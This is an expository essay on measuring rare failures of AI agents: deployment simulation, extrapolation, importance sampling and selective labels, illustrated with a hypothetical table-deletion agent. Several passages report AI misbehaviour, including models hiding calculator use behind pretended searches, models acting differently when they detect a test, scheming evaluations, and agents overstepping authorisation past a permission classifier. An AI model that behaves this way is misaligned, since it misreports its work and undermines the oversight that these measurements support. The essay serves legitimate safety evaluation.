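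The 271 million miles cover many versions of Waymo's software and hardware. Waymo pools the releases because dividing the miles among them would make the statistics weaker. It also notes that its cities get hardly any snow, and Quartz (2026) reports analysts' caution that the cars drive only on urban roads mapped in advance. Pooling is reasonable for judging the service as a whole, but there is much less evidence about how the latest release copes with unusual situations.

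### Near misses

Because deaths are so rare, safety researchers also count less serious events that might predict them. Someone might infer from an 82% drop in injuries that deaths have probably fallen by about as much.

Waymo's own figures show how far off such an estimate can be. By the same backward calculation, its cars were in about 183 crashes with any injury, where human drivers would have had about 1,024. About one in 61 of Waymo's injury crashes was serious or fatal, compared with one in 18 for human drivers. Applying the human ratio to Waymo's injury crashes would have predicted about ten serious or fatal ones, but there were three.

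In this case the estimate would have been too pessimistic, but it could as easily be too optimistic. Waymo gives this as a reason for counting serious injuries and deaths together. If a technology caused fatal crashes but hardly any serious injuries, counting only the injuries would make it look very safe.

Researchers can also test a system on accidents that have already happened. Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes between human drivers in Chandler, Arizona, and ran simulations in which its software replaced one of the drivers. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started it, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. This is good evidence about how the software handles the kinds of fatal crashes that human drivers cause, but a driverless car could also have fatal accidents that no human driver would have had.

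For the company, a near miss might be a wrong deletion that an engineer stopped in time or that a backup reversed. Near misses could be much more common than permanent losses, and each could expose a cause that the company can fix. The false alarm that Petrov dealt with was a near miss of this kind. Programmers learned from it exactly what to change in the software, but not how often future false alarms would occur.

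Turning near misses into a failure rate is harder. An agent might take more care when it knows that an action is permanent, so its mistakes with recoverable files could make it look worse than it is. But it might not realise that a deletion is permanent, and then it would take no extra care. Someone would have to check how often a near miss becomes a real loss, which again requires real losses.

*Are there lessons from high-reliability engineering for AGI safety?* describes how high-reliability engineers build a detailed model of how a device works, predict what each test should measure and treat any mismatch as a sign that they have overlooked something. They rely on this more than on counting failures. Former colleagues of the essay's author built equipment for the Parker Solar Probe that worked on its first trip into the sun's outer atmosphere, even though they could not have tested it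 there. The essay argues that nobody understands advanced AI nearly well enough to do the same.

### Replaying real conversations

A developer can avoid some of the waiting by testing a new model on situations an older one has already encountered. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues tried this at OpenAI in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*.

The researchers took real conversations between users and a released ChatGPT model, with identifying details removed, and picked a user's message at random from each. They had a new, unreleased model reply to that message, given the conversation up to that point. Another model graded the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, from hateful content to lying about the use of tools. The share of replies with each fault was the forecast of how often the new model would show it after release. Once the model was released, the same grader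 examined its real conversations to check the forecast.

The study covered about 1.3 million conversations with four models in the GPT-5 series, which OpenAI deployed between August 2025 and March 2026. The team looked back at the earlier releases, but for GPT-5.4 it fixed its forecasts before seeing the results. It registered a first set of forecasts before the release, then replaced them after the release, once it had made the simulation more realistic.

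OpenAI already had a test made of difficult prompts, chosen because they had caused earlier models to misbehave. Williams and colleagues compared this test with the simulation on types of forbidden content whose real frequency changed by at least half from one model to the next. The simulation correctly predicted whether the frequency would rise or fall in 12 of 13 cases (92%), and the difficult prompts did so in 7 (54%). With smaller changes included, the simulation was right in 20 of 27 cases and the difficult prompts in 16. The difference is encouraging, but it is based on few cases.

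The simulation did less well against the simpler forecast that each rate would stay the same as the previous model's. For GPT-5.4, it was closer to the actual rate in 11 of 20 categories and no better on average. It was closer in 8 of the 11 categories where the rate changed by at least half, but developers learn which categories those are only after the release.

That result also suggests that the count need not restart from zero after every update, because the old model's record was a decent guide to the new one for many kinds of misbehaviour. The record is least useful when the new model has a new flaw.

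GPT-5.1 introduced a failure that OpenAI calls calculator hacking, in which the model used its web browser to do arithmetic while acting as if it had searched for something. Williams and colleagues later found that an automated audit of simulated replies would have revealed this before release. But the simulation badly underestimated how often it would happen in GPT-5.4, predicting 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies when the real figure was 35.2, about 21 times as many. The previous model's rate of 11 per 100,000 would have been a better estimate.

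OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) traces most of this error to differences between the simulated system and the real one, and calculates that without them the largest error in any category would have been about 2.5-fold. The typical error across all its predictions was 1.5-fold, which is impressive for events this uncommon. But a developer deciding whether to release a model would still want to know which forecast is wrong by a factor of 21.

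### Too rare to appear

Williams and colleagues also calculated how common a new kind of misbehaviour would have to be for them to be confident of finding it. They assumed that their audit would detect anything that appeared at least ten times in about 700,000 replies, and they allowed for up to ten new kinds. They would have a 95% chance of catching all of them if each occurred in about 0.003% of replies. If a single appearance were enough and there were only one new kind, the rule of three would put the threshold at about 0.0004%.

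The company's unclear deletions make up 0.002% of its agents' actions. If we count each action as the study counts a reply, an agent could mishandle all of these deletions and still fall below the study's threshold. More plausibly, an agent would mishandle only a few of them. If it got 1% wrong, a sample of 700,000 actions would contain about 14 unclear deletions and have only a 13% chance of including even one mistake.

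The company has an advantage because it already knows what it is looking for. OpenAI says that its method can't be expected to measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. An agent that mishandled a quarter of the unclear deletions would fail about that often, so the company might be able to measure the failure rate of a terrible agent but not of a fairly good one. OpenAI also warns that a failure that happens once in ten million conversations is unlikely to appear in a simulation of one million. Williams and colleagues suggest deliberately sampling more of the dangerous situations and correcting for this afterwards, which is one of several ways to estimate the rate of failures too rare to observe.

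Agents also make the simulation harder to run, because an unreleased model acting on live systems might cause the damage that the developers are trying to predict. In a separate test with about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI's employees, Williams and colleagues had another model simulate the responses of the agent's tools. At first, a model comparing real and simulated sessions mistook the simulated one for the real one only 11.6% of the time. This rose to 49.5% once the tool simulator could consult the original session, the code as it stood at the time, and past tool responses. A rate of 50% would mean that the comparing model could not tell the sessions apart.

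Outsiders don't have such records. *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) repeated the exercise with about 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection. The forecasts were surprisingly good for ordinary chat, but the errors were about 37 times larger for six kinds of misbehaviour most closely tied to agents' work, such as misrepresenting what they have completed.

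### When a model recognises the test

All of these calculations assume that a model behaves the same way in tests as in real use. But a model may behave differently when it detects that it is being tested, which is called evaluation awareness.

Williams and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 transcripts of its own work and asked whether each came from real use or a test. For six sets of traditional tests, covering mathematics, coding and misbehaviour, it answered "test" for 98.9% to 100% of the transcripts. It gave the same answer for 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of simulated ones. It often relied on obvious clues, such as exam-style questions or a request for a file called solution.py. Its mistakes about real conversations mostly involved users who were trying out the model or wanted help with schoolwork.

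Recognising a test when asked is different from thinking about it unprompted. In tests of whether the model would scheme against its developers, its written reasoning explicitly mentioned such a test in 26.8% of transcripts, compared with 0.018% of real conversations. Broader reasoning about how people would monitor or judge it appeared in 62% of the scheming tests and 76% of tests for cheating, compared with 0.12% of real conversations. These thoughts also seemed to influence its decisions more often in the alignment tests than in the simulated conversations.

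Replaying real conversations removes most of the clues that the model is being tested, but rare situations come up about as rarely in the replays as in real use. Testers therefore have to stage these situations to test the model on thousands of them.

### Does a staged crisis give itself away?

A rare and dangerous situation may look like a test even if every detail is realistic. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute, suggests this may be unavoidable. Many of the risks testers care about arise only in high-stakes tasks that people probably don't yet give to models. For a model with this information, the task alone could be reasonable evidence of a test.

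Suppose the company's developers stage 10,000 ambiguous deletion requests before they release an agent, which then receives 20 real ones in its first year. An agent that assumed every such request was staged would be right 99.8% of the time. Making the tests more realistic wouldn't help, because the request itself would still suggest a test. In the other 0.2% of cases, the assumption would be dangerous if it made the agent less careful with a real database.

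Testers often check realism by asking people. *Pressure Reveals Character* (2026) tested 24 models in scenarios designed to tempt or pressure them, and human raters gave the scenarios an average of 4.10 out of 5 for realism and 3.86 for plausibility. Those are respectable scores, but people and models may notice different things, and a believable situation can still be one that almost never happens.

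More recent evidence comes from *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026), which was published in November and followed a security incident at the UK institute in July. The investigators put several models into simulated computer systems and read their reasoning. Most of the models, in more than half of their runs, considered whether internet services such as GitHub were simulated. They often changed their minds, and every model except GPT-6 Astra more often said the services were real than simulated.

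The study points out that such suspicions could distort the results in either direction. A model that thinks the systems are fake may do things it would never do to real ones, which makes it look more dangerous than it is. A model that thinks someone is testing its alignment may behave better than usual. If an agent handled 3,000 staged deletions perfectly because it recognised that they were staged, the rule of three would bound its failure rate only in tests, not in real work.

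The company could avoid some of this by replaying its own past cases. Each time it learned what an engineer had really wanted, it could save the request and everything the agent could see, then test each new model on the case with simulated tools. The situations would be real, and the company would not have to rebuild its whole record after an update, because a new model could work through all the old cases in an afternoon. The developers would have to avoid training on these cases. After five years they would have 50 cases, and a model that got all 50 right could still have a failure rate of about 6%.

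## Can failures too rare to observe still be estimated?

An agent that handles 50 saved deletion requests correctly may still get some of them wrong on another run, because language models usually choose their words partly at random. If it mishandles one of the requests once in 200 runs and practically never mishandles the others, testing each request once will almost certainly reveal no errors. Running each request several thousand times with simulated tools would show which one it sometimes mishandles.

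Researchers use this extra information for extrapolation and importance sampling. In extrapolation, they measure how likely a model is to fail on each of many test cases, then extend the pattern among the worst cases to a much larger number of cases. In importance sampling, they sample from a version of the model that fails more often and correct for the difference. Extrapolation is mainly useful when the dangerous situation is rare, while importance sampling is mainly useful when the situation is known but the model seldom responds badly to it.

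### Extrapolating from the worst cases

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) starts from a query's "elicitation probability", the probability that a model's response to that query shows a particular behaviour. A model may refuse a dangerous request nearly every time and still have a small chance of complying. One refusal doesn't show whether that chance is one in a thousand or one in a million.

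If a model answers n queries once each, the chance that at least one answer shows the behaviour is

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ)

where p₁ is the elicitation probability of the first query, and so on. Small probabilities add up. With 100,000 queries at one in 100,000 each, the chance of at least one failure is 63%. But much of the risk often comes from the few worst queries, and a large deployment will probably include worse ones than a small test did. Jones and colleagues therefore try to forecast how bad the worst will be.

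They first convert each probability p into a score, using natural logarithms:

score = −log(−log p)

They chose this scale with the help of extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample. Under fairly general conditions, the largest values follow one of three patterns, whatever the rest of the data look like. In the Gumbel pattern, which Jones and colleagues assume here, the highest scores lie close to a straight line:

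log(share of queries above a score) = a × score + b

They find a and b by fitting the line to the ten highest scores in the test, then extend the line to rarer queries. In a test of 1,000 queries, these scores run roughly from the worst query in 100 to the worst in 1,000. The example below uses invented numbers and, for simplicity, only two measured points.

| How rare the query is | Score | Elicitation probability | Source |
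|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | −2.63 | 0.0001% | measured |
| 1 in 1,000 | −2.22 | 0.01% | measured |
| 1 in 10,000 | −1.81 | 0.2% | forecast |
| 1 in 100,000 | −1.41 | 1.7% | forecast |

The score rises by about 0.41 each time the number of queries grows tenfold. Testers who sampled one response to each of the 1,000 queries would almost certainly see no failures. But the line implies that a deployment with 100,000 queries would include one query that produces a failure about once in 60 attempts.

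To test the method, Jones and colleagues had a model write 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, all meant to extract information about that substance. They used between 100 and 1,000 of these queries to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others. In most of the experiments, this was the probability that the model would produce one specific harmful sentence, which they could calculate without generating thousands of responses.

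The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and 86% of the time in one favourable setting, forecasting from 900 queries to 90,000. The average error was about 50-fold, so some of the misses must have been very large, although the probabilities themselves were very small. Larger tests reduced the average error from about 100-fold with 100 queries to about 20-fold with 1,000.

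For safety, the most important errors are forecasts that are too low, because they could persuade a developer to release a dangerous model. Forecasts made by fitting a line to the ten highest scores were too low 34% of the time. Forecasts from a simpler method, which fitted a bell curve to all the scores, were too low 72% of the time.

Another experiment tested choices closer to those an agent makes. The team generated 100,000 system prompts, the standing instructions that a developer gives a model, for assistants in fields such as sales and medicine. They gave the model multiple-choice questions about whether to gain power, avoid being shut down or move important information outside its system. The forecast of the highest probability of a bad choice was off by 5 percentage points on average. It was off by 14 points where no system prompt in the test had made the bad choice the more likely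 one. Jones and colleagues caution that a model's multiple-choice answers may not match what it does in open-ended work.

### Cases unlike the ones in the test

In all these experiments, the test and deployment queries came from the same source, and there were at most a thousand times as many deployment queries as test queries. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) examines what happens when the test leaves out a rare kind of input by chance.

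Suppose one deletion request in 5,000 concerns a table whose name suggests scratch data but which holds customer records. A test of 1,000 requests has an 82% chance of including none of these, while a deployment with 100,000 requests would include about 20. If the test includes none, its ten worst scores all come from other kinds of request, and a line through them wouldn't show how badly the agent handles the misleading names. Fitting the line better wouldn't help if performance on common requests carries little information about performance on the rare ones.

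Schwarzer and Niekum found errors like this on real prompts. They took prompts marked as toxic from the WildChat collection and forecast the highest probability that a model would begin its reply with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models they tried, which ranged from 270 million to 32 billion parameters. In one example, which they picked to illustrate a large error, the actual probability was about 60 times the forecast.

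This is more worrying than the 34% that Jones and colleagues reported. One model wrote all their queries for each substance from one set of instructions, so the worst queries may have resembled the rest more closely than real users' worst prompts resemble their other prompts. Schwarzer and Niekum also show that the usual way of estimating each test score's rarity tends to push forecasts upwards. That bias offers little protection against a kind of input that the test left out, though it may make the method look cautious.

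One proposal is to train the model so that its worst failures are easier to forecast. The training process repeatedly splits a large set of tasks at random into a small test and a large mock deployment, forecasts the worst scores in the deployment from the test, and adjusts the model to reduce the error. A safeguard allows only adjustments that would lower a task's risk. Without it, forecasts for one model became more accurate, but the probability of its worst failure rose from about 11% to over 50%.

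In a game where a language model had to keep a password secret, this training cut the squared forecast error by a factor of about 60, so the typical error shrank about eightfold. In a simple grid world where an agent had to avoid traps, it cut the squared error by a factor of 14. Training the grid-world agent only to perform better worked just as well, cutting the squared error by a factor of 15.

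The language models had at most 8 billion parameters, and the training required scores on sets of tasks as large as those in deployment, which a company with 20 unclear deletions a year doesn't have. In the password game, both this training and ordinary training against leaks lowered the highest leak probability by about 40 orders of magnitude. Nobody needs a forecast for leaks that unlikely, so the proposal is most interesting for failures that training can't remove.

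### Sampling from a more failure-prone model

Importance sampling begins with a second model that resembles the real one but fails more often. Let p(x) be the probability that the real model gives response x, and q(x) the probability that the sampling model gives it. Let h(x) be 1 if the response is a failure and 0 if it isn't. Testers draw k responses from the sampling model and calculate

estimated failure rate = (1/k) × the sum of h(x) × p(x)/q(x) over all k responses

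The weight of a response is p(x)/q(x), its probability under the real model divided by its probability under the sampling model. If a failure is 1,000 times as likely under the sampling model as under the real one, it counts as a thousandth of a failure.

An agent might, for example, mishandle a particular request in 10 of every 100,000 runs, deleting the wrong table in two of them and the right table along with its backups in the other eight. Testers who ran the agent 1,000 times would have a 90% chance of seeing neither failure.

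The sampling model deletes the wrong table in 5% of runs and the backups in 20%. In 1,000 runs, it deletes the wrong table about 50 times and the backups about 200 times. Each failure of either kind has a weight of 0.0004 (0.00002/0.05 for a wrong table and 0.00008/0.2 for lost backups). The weights of the 250 failures add up to 0.1, and dividing by 1,000 runs gives 0.0001, the correct rate of one in 10,000.

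Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, applied this to harmful answers. They first showed how much an ordinary test can miss by giving 313 harmful queries to five models whose weights anyone can download. The queries used no tricks to get round the models' safety training, and a separate AI model judged the answers. The table shows the share of queries that produced at least one harmful answer.

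| Model | Single most likely answer | 10,000 sampled answers |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

For Olmo-3-7B, the number of queries rose from one to 56. But this kind of count is very sensitive to the judge's mistakes. If a judge wrongly flagged one in 10,000 harmless answers, about 63% of safe queries would appear to produce at least one harmful answer in 10,000 samples. Olmo's low count suggests that the judge's false alarms were rarer than that, at least on Olmo's answers.

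With importance sampling, Angell and colleagues matched the results of this brute-force sampling using 10 to 20 times fewer samples. They could estimate a failure probability of around one in 10,000 from 500 responses. A set of 500 responses from the real model would contain no failures 95% of the time.

The estimated probabilities also depended heavily on wording. Another model rephrased each query in 25 ways without trying to make it more likely to get a harmful answer. For one query, Phi-4's estimated chance of a harmful answer went from about one in a million to 19%. An estimate for one phrasing is therefore a poor guide to how often users will get a harmful answer.

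The team then combined this approach with extreme value theory, using estimates for 30% of the reworded queries to predict the worst cases among the other 70%. The predictions were fairly accurate, but the team split the rewordings at random, so nearly every query in the larger group had close variants in the smaller one.

### A way of failing that never turns up

The formula is correct on average if the sampling model has some chance of producing every failure the real model can produce. In practice, that chance also has to be large enough for the failure to appear in the sample.

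In the deletion example, the sampling model might instead delete the wrong table in 25% of runs and the backups in only one run in a million. A sample of 1,000 runs would then include about 250 in which the wrong table was deleted, and 99.9% of such samples would include none in which the backups were deleted. The estimate would then be one in 50,000, five times too low. The sample would not look suspicious, because it would contain plenty of failures, all with the same small weight.

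About one in 1,000 such samples would include a lost backup. Its weight of 80 would raise the estimate to about 8%, which is 800 times too high. The average over many samples would still be exactly right, but a tester normally has only one sample.

Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026), in *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, had the same problem with real code. They estimated how often versions of Qwen3-8B, most of them further trained to write secure code, still made particular security mistakes. An automated check classified each piece of code as secure or insecure. For one task, a large direct count found 21 failures, which put the true rate at about 1.2 in 10,000. Two importance-sampling estimates were roughly 60 and 80 times too low, because the sampled failures included none of the failing programs from the direct count. The 95% confidence intervals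 did not reflect the size of these errors, since both ended below 3% of the true rate. For another task, one of the estimates was 11 times too high.

The team's preferred method measures the failure rate in a failure-prone version of the model and extends a straight line back to the real model, taking the slope from the probabilities of the failures it sampled. Of 41 estimates, 37 were within a factor of three of the direct count, for failure rates down to a few in 100,000. Each sampling run needed only 1,024 labelled pieces of code. In the case with the 21 failures, the estimate was about 30% too high. The method was less accurate in other cases, with one estimate too low by a factor of eight and another too high by a factor of five.

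Reichherzer and colleagues could explain the errors because they had direct counts for comparison. A tester who uses these methods because direct counting is impractical would not know which failures were missing.

### One in a billion

The rarer an event is, the harder it is to check an estimate of its probability. Measuring a one-in-a-billion probability to within about 10% by direct sampling would take around 100 billion runs. In *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, Yang, Mittal and colleagues at Columbia University (2026) avoided this problem by choosing events whose probabilities they could calculate with less computation.

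Most of the researchers' 319 events were the appearance of a particular word or word fragment in a short passage. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next word at each step, so the researchers could calculate how likely a word was to appear without waiting for it. They also tested word combinations, and passages that a simple classifier rated as profane.

The researchers tested the method on two small models, GPT-2 Small with about 120 million parameters and a version of Gemma-2 with about 2.6 billion. For GPT-2 events with probabilities between one in a billion and one in 10 million, they needed only 128 samples per estimate after training the sampling model. About 95% of those estimates were within a factor of roughly 15 of the true value. Even counting that training, the method was on average more than 800 times as efficient as direct sampling for single-word events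 rarer than one in 10 million.

The savings were much smaller when an event required three particular words. They reached at most 35-fold when the words had to appear in a fixed order and 11-fold when they could appear in any order. Part of the difference is that these events were less rare. But allowing any order also creates more ways for the event to happen, and the sampling model has to cover them all. A failure such as an agent losing data can happen in far more ways still.

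Yang and colleagues say that such methods remain difficult to evaluate on complex real failures because nobody has reliable probabilities to compare the estimates with. Their results show that importance sampling can estimate probabilities as low as one in a billion when the event is easy to define, but not that such an estimate would be accurate for an agent's catastrophic mistake.

### Models that only return answers

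Angell and colleagues' version of importance sampling requires access to a model's weights, which customers of the leading AI companies don't have. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) uses a method that requires only sending prompts and reading the responses. The paper studies how often models produce extremely long answers, which waste money and computing time, and how often open-weight models fall into repetition.

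The method estimates the probability of a rare event in stages. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, the event was an answer of at least 20,000 tokens. The first stage used 1,000 random prompts, and the longest tenth of the answers had at least 878 tokens. The next stage varied the prompts that produced those long answers, kept only variations whose answers were also at least 878 tokens, and again selected the longest tenth. After three such selections, the cut-off was 8,118 tokens, and 33.5% of the answers in the last batch reached 20,000. The estimated probability is therefore 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.335, or about one in 3,000. This estimate took 3,700 prompts.

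The staged approach works because an 8,000-token answer is partway to a 20,000-token one, but a decision about whether to delete a table has no intermediate stages.

The estimate also depends on where the prompts come from. In this study, the prompts were random strings of tokens, and a safety filter blocked 73% of the initial prompts sent to Claude. When the researchers generated the strings from a different model's vocabulary, some estimates changed by a factor of up to about 100. Eshra and colleagues therefore describe their figures as a common measure for comparing models, not as estimates of what happens in deployment.

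### What carries over to an agent's decisions

With these methods, the hypothetical company or the model's developer could use the saved deletion requests to estimate an agent's chance of getting each one wrong, instead of only recording that the agent got it right once. The estimate needn't be very precise unless it is close to the error rate the company can accept. Suppose that rate is one wrong deletion in 1,000. If the estimate is one in 100,000, the true rate would be acceptable even if it were ten times higher. If the estimate is one in 2,000, an error that large would put the true rate over the limit.

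But better estimates for the saved requests wouldn't add new kinds of request. By the rule of three, with only 50 cases there could still be many kinds of request that the agent handles badly. Extrapolation wouldn't help much either, because the ten highest scores would make up a fifth of the data and might not represent the extremes at all.

Generated requests would add variety, but the estimates could depend heavily on how the requests were written. The hundredfold changes that Eshra and colleagues found came from switching between artificial sources of prompts, and Angell and colleagues found even larger changes from rewording a single query. Importance sampling can make an estimate for invented requests very precise without making it more relevant to what engineers actually type.

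Long agent sessions are also hard to handle. The weight of a response is the product of a ratio for every token in it, so small differences compound. If each token is 1% more likely under the real model than under the sampling model, the weight is about 1.6 after 50 tokens and about 21,000 after 1,000. Yang and colleagues went no further than 50 tokens, but an agent may write many thousands. Agents also read the output of tools as they work, and testers would have to simulate those tools.

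These problems may ease as simulations and sampling methods improve. The need for an automatic test of failure is harder to avoid. The studies detected failures by counting particular words, measuring the length of answers, running checks on code or using an AI judge. A program can easily detect that an agent has deleted a table. But half of the company's requests never get a clear verdict, and for those the program can't check whether the deletion was a mistake.

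Mistaken labels can also distort the estimate more here than in an ordinary test. In the example where importance sampling gave the correct rate, about 750 of the 1,000 sampled runs were harmless, and each had a weight of about 1.33. If the judge wrongly marked one of them as a failure, the estimate would rise from one in 10,000 to about one in 700.

Mislabelled cases create a different problem for extrapolation. Suppose the company's records wrongly show that an engineer wanted a table kept. An agent that correctly deletes it 99% of the time would then appear to fail 99% of the time. That corresponds to a score of 4.6, compared with −2.2 for a genuine failure probability of one in 10,000. The mislabelled case would be among the ten highest scores and would strongly affect the forecast for the whole deployment.

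## What happens when no one can say which decision was right?

Half of the hypothetical company's unclear deletions never get a clear verdict, and some of the verdicts on the other half may be wrong. Whether more evidence would help depends on why the decision was ambiguous.

### Four sources of ambiguity

Sometimes the instruction is unclear, as when an engineer asks an agent to "get rid of the old data". Asking the engineer beforehand usually clarifies the instruction. Later evidence may not show what the engineer meant, and it can't if the engineer never had anything definite in mind.

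Sometimes the agent is missing a fact. It may know which table the engineer means but not whether another team still uses it. More evidence helps most in these cases, because checking access logs or asking the other team will usually answer the question.

Outcomes can also come late or depend on luck. Suppose an agent deletes a table without checking for a backup, and nobody ever needs the data. The decision was careless even though it did no harm. *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization* (2026) warns against scoring decisions by their outcomes, since a choice that made sense given what the decision-maker knew can still turn out badly. Reviewers can wait for late outcomes, but luck averages out only over many similar decisions, and rare decisions don't provide many.

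Finally, people may disagree about values. A privacy lawyer may want the company to delete former customers' records quickly, while an analyst wants to keep them for research. Evidence could narrow the dispute, perhaps by showing that nobody has opened the records in years. But the two could agree on every fact and still disagree about how much privacy is worth.

### Only the chosen option has an outcome

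Even where evidence would settle the question, the decision can prevent anyone from collecting it. If a judge releases a defendant on bail, the court finds out whether the defendant comes back for the next hearing, but if the judge refuses bail, nobody finds out what the defendant would have done. Lakkaraju and colleagues described this problem formally in 2017 in *The Selective Labels Problem*. The cases with known outcomes are the ones that earlier decision-makers let through, so they aren't a random sample of all cases.

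Suppose a reviewer handles 1,000 requests to delete data, approves 800 and refuses 200. Eight of the approved deletions turn out to be harmful, so 99% of the approvals were right. Two very different reviewers could have produced this record, so the 99% figure alone doesn't show good judgement.

| | Refuses at random | Has excellent judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests among the 800 approved | 8 | 8 |
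| Harmful requests among the 200 refused | 2 | 200 |
| Miss rate | 80% | 4% |

The company sees only the first row. The random reviewer looks accurate because most requests are harmless and nobody carries out the refused deletions to see what would have happened.

Medical researchers have studied a closely related problem, called verification bias, since the 1980s. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) explains that estimates of a test's accuracy can be wrong when doctors confirm the diagnosis only in patients they have selected for a more definitive test.

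A longer record of the same kind doesn't help. Mansouri (2026), in *Hidden Tails*, gives an example in which people know the outcome in only a quarter of cases, and half of those known cases are harmful. One model predicts that every case is harmless and another that every case is harmful, so they do equally well on the known cases, and would still do so with a million more records. Which model is better overall depends on the hidden cases. If those are all harmless, the first model is wrong in 12.5% of all cases and the second in 87.5%. If they are all harmful, the figures are reversed.

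People have to assume something about the hidden cases to get any further. Mansouri's method sets a limit on how far their odds of harm can differ from those of similar known cases, then calculates every level of risk that limit allows. If the odds of harm among the 200 refused requests were at most ten times those among the approved ones, at most about 18 of the refusals prevented harm, and the reviewer missed at least 30% of the harmful requests. The records don't show whether ten is the right limit.

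Uncovering some of the hidden outcomes is better. In experiments with loans whose repayment was already known, Mansouri concealed some outcomes and then recovered about 16% of them. Choosing the ones that mattered most to the estimate removed a median of 61% of the ambiguity, compared with 16% for a random choice. This works only when the outcome can be found. A hospital can trace a patient who went elsewhere for treatment, and the company can ask an engineer whether a refused deletion was really wanted, but nobody can look up what a jailed defendant would have done if released.

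Court decisions offer a partial solution to this problem because some judges are more lenient than others. If similar cases reach judges at random, the defendants released by lenient judges give some idea of how defendants jailed by stricter judges would have behaved if released. The comparison fails for defendants whom every judge would jail.

An automatic gate that learns from its own record can also lock in its mistakes. *Does Scaling Toward AGI Depend on What System-1 Lets System-2 Execute?* (2026) describes how this happens in AI agents. The gate gives an action a low score and blocks it, so nobody observes the outcome and nothing corrects the score. The paper suggests giving every proposed action at least a small chance of running. For irreversible deletions, that would mean occasionally allowing one that the gate has scored as ruinous. The company could instead run the deletion on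 a copy of the database, but this would show only what disappeared, not whether the engineer wanted it gone.

When nobody can know what the outcome would have been, an expert's guess may be the only substitute. *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (2026) uses such guesses in predicting neurological recovery, because treatment decisions can hide whether a patient would have recovered. It assesses a model in the usual way on patients whose outcome is certain and uses experts' guesses for the rest. How useful those guesses are depends on how reliably experts can make them.

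### When the verdicts are wrong

Suppose an agent gets 1% of its decisions wrong, and reviewers get 5% of their verdicts wrong at random, whether the decision was good or bad. In 10,000 decisions, the agent makes 100 mistakes, and the reviewers correctly mark 95 of them. They also mark 495 of the 9,900 good decisions as mistakes. They therefore record 590 mistakes, an error rate of 5.9%, but 84% of those were good decisions. If developers trained the agent on these recorded mistakes, they would mostly be teaching it to avoid good decisions.

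In general, if e is the true error rate and w is the share of wrong verdicts, then

measured error rate = e × (1 − w) + (1 − e) × w

When mistakes are rare, most of the measured error rate comes from correct decisions wrongly counted as mistakes. If the agent improved from one mistake in 100 decisions to one in 1,000, its measured error rate would fall only from 5.9% to 5.1%, and even a perfect agent would score 5%.

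The company could calculate the true rate if it knew exactly what share of verdicts reviewers get wrong (w). With a measured rate of 5.9%, the true rate is 2.1% if w is 4%, 1% if w is 5%, and under 0.5% if w is 5.5%. To estimate w that precisely, the company would need thousands of cases with answers it could trust, but it has ten cases a year, and their answers are doubtful.

Wrong verdicts may also be systematic. If the reviewers misread the same requests as the agent, they will approve its mistakes, and the measured error rate could be lower than the true one.

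Automated tests don't avoid the problem. *AuraForge* (2026) examines 179 wrong verdicts from human-written and generated tests of whether code is secure. In 124 of them, the test reported a security problem that wasn't there. One recurring cause was that the test's writer had a particular implementation in mind. In other cases the security requirement was unclear, for example about whether it covered a related bug that wasn't in the original report.

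### A test built from ambiguous requests

Researchers can still test a system on ambiguous requests if they decide in advance which answers count as correct. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, April 2026) tested Claude Code's auto mode this way. Anthropic had reported a 17% miss rate for auto mode on ordinary traffic.

Researchers wrote 128 requests to clean up branches, cancel computing jobs, restart services or delete stored files. The wording ranged from an explicit command to a remark that something "could use attention". A fixed rule determined what each user had authorised, such as only that user's own jobs with a certain ticket number in a certain queue. The agent attempted 253 actions that changed something, and 142 of them went beyond what the user had authorised. Auto mode let 115 of those 142 through, a miss rate of 81.0%.

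Part of the reason was that auto mode doesn't send every kind of action to its classifier. On the 160 actions that the classifier did check, it missed 70.3% of the unauthorised ones and blocked 31.9% of the authorised ones. Since it blocked only about 30% of the unauthorised actions, a block on these requests was no evidence that the agent had overstepped.

Ji and colleagues point out that these figures don't contradict Anthropic's 17%. They made their workload deliberately ambiguous by placing authorised and forbidden targets side by side, whereas Anthropic measured accidental overstepping in everyday work. They also tested only one model, and Anthropic has changed the product since. But the company's unclear deletions are probably more like this workload than ordinary traffic, so a miss rate measured on ordinary traffic could badly mislead it.

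Higher stakes made the system more cautious but no better at telling which actions called for caution. When Ji and colleagues moved the requests from low-impact settings to high-impact ones, such as live services, the false alarm rate across all actions rose from 9.2% to 34.8%, while the miss rate fell only from 88.1% to 74.7%.

Missing facts seem a more likely cause of the misses than vague wording. The miss rate was 80.8% for the most explicit commands and 87.8% for the vaguest, but it dipped to 72.7% in between. The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's commands but not what those commands return, so it may be unable to tell who owns a job. Ji and colleagues suspect that it reacts more to how many things a command affects than to whether the user authorised it. Giving it more information could help, but Anthropic deliberately withholds some of the agent's output so that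 the agent can't persuade the classifier to approve something.

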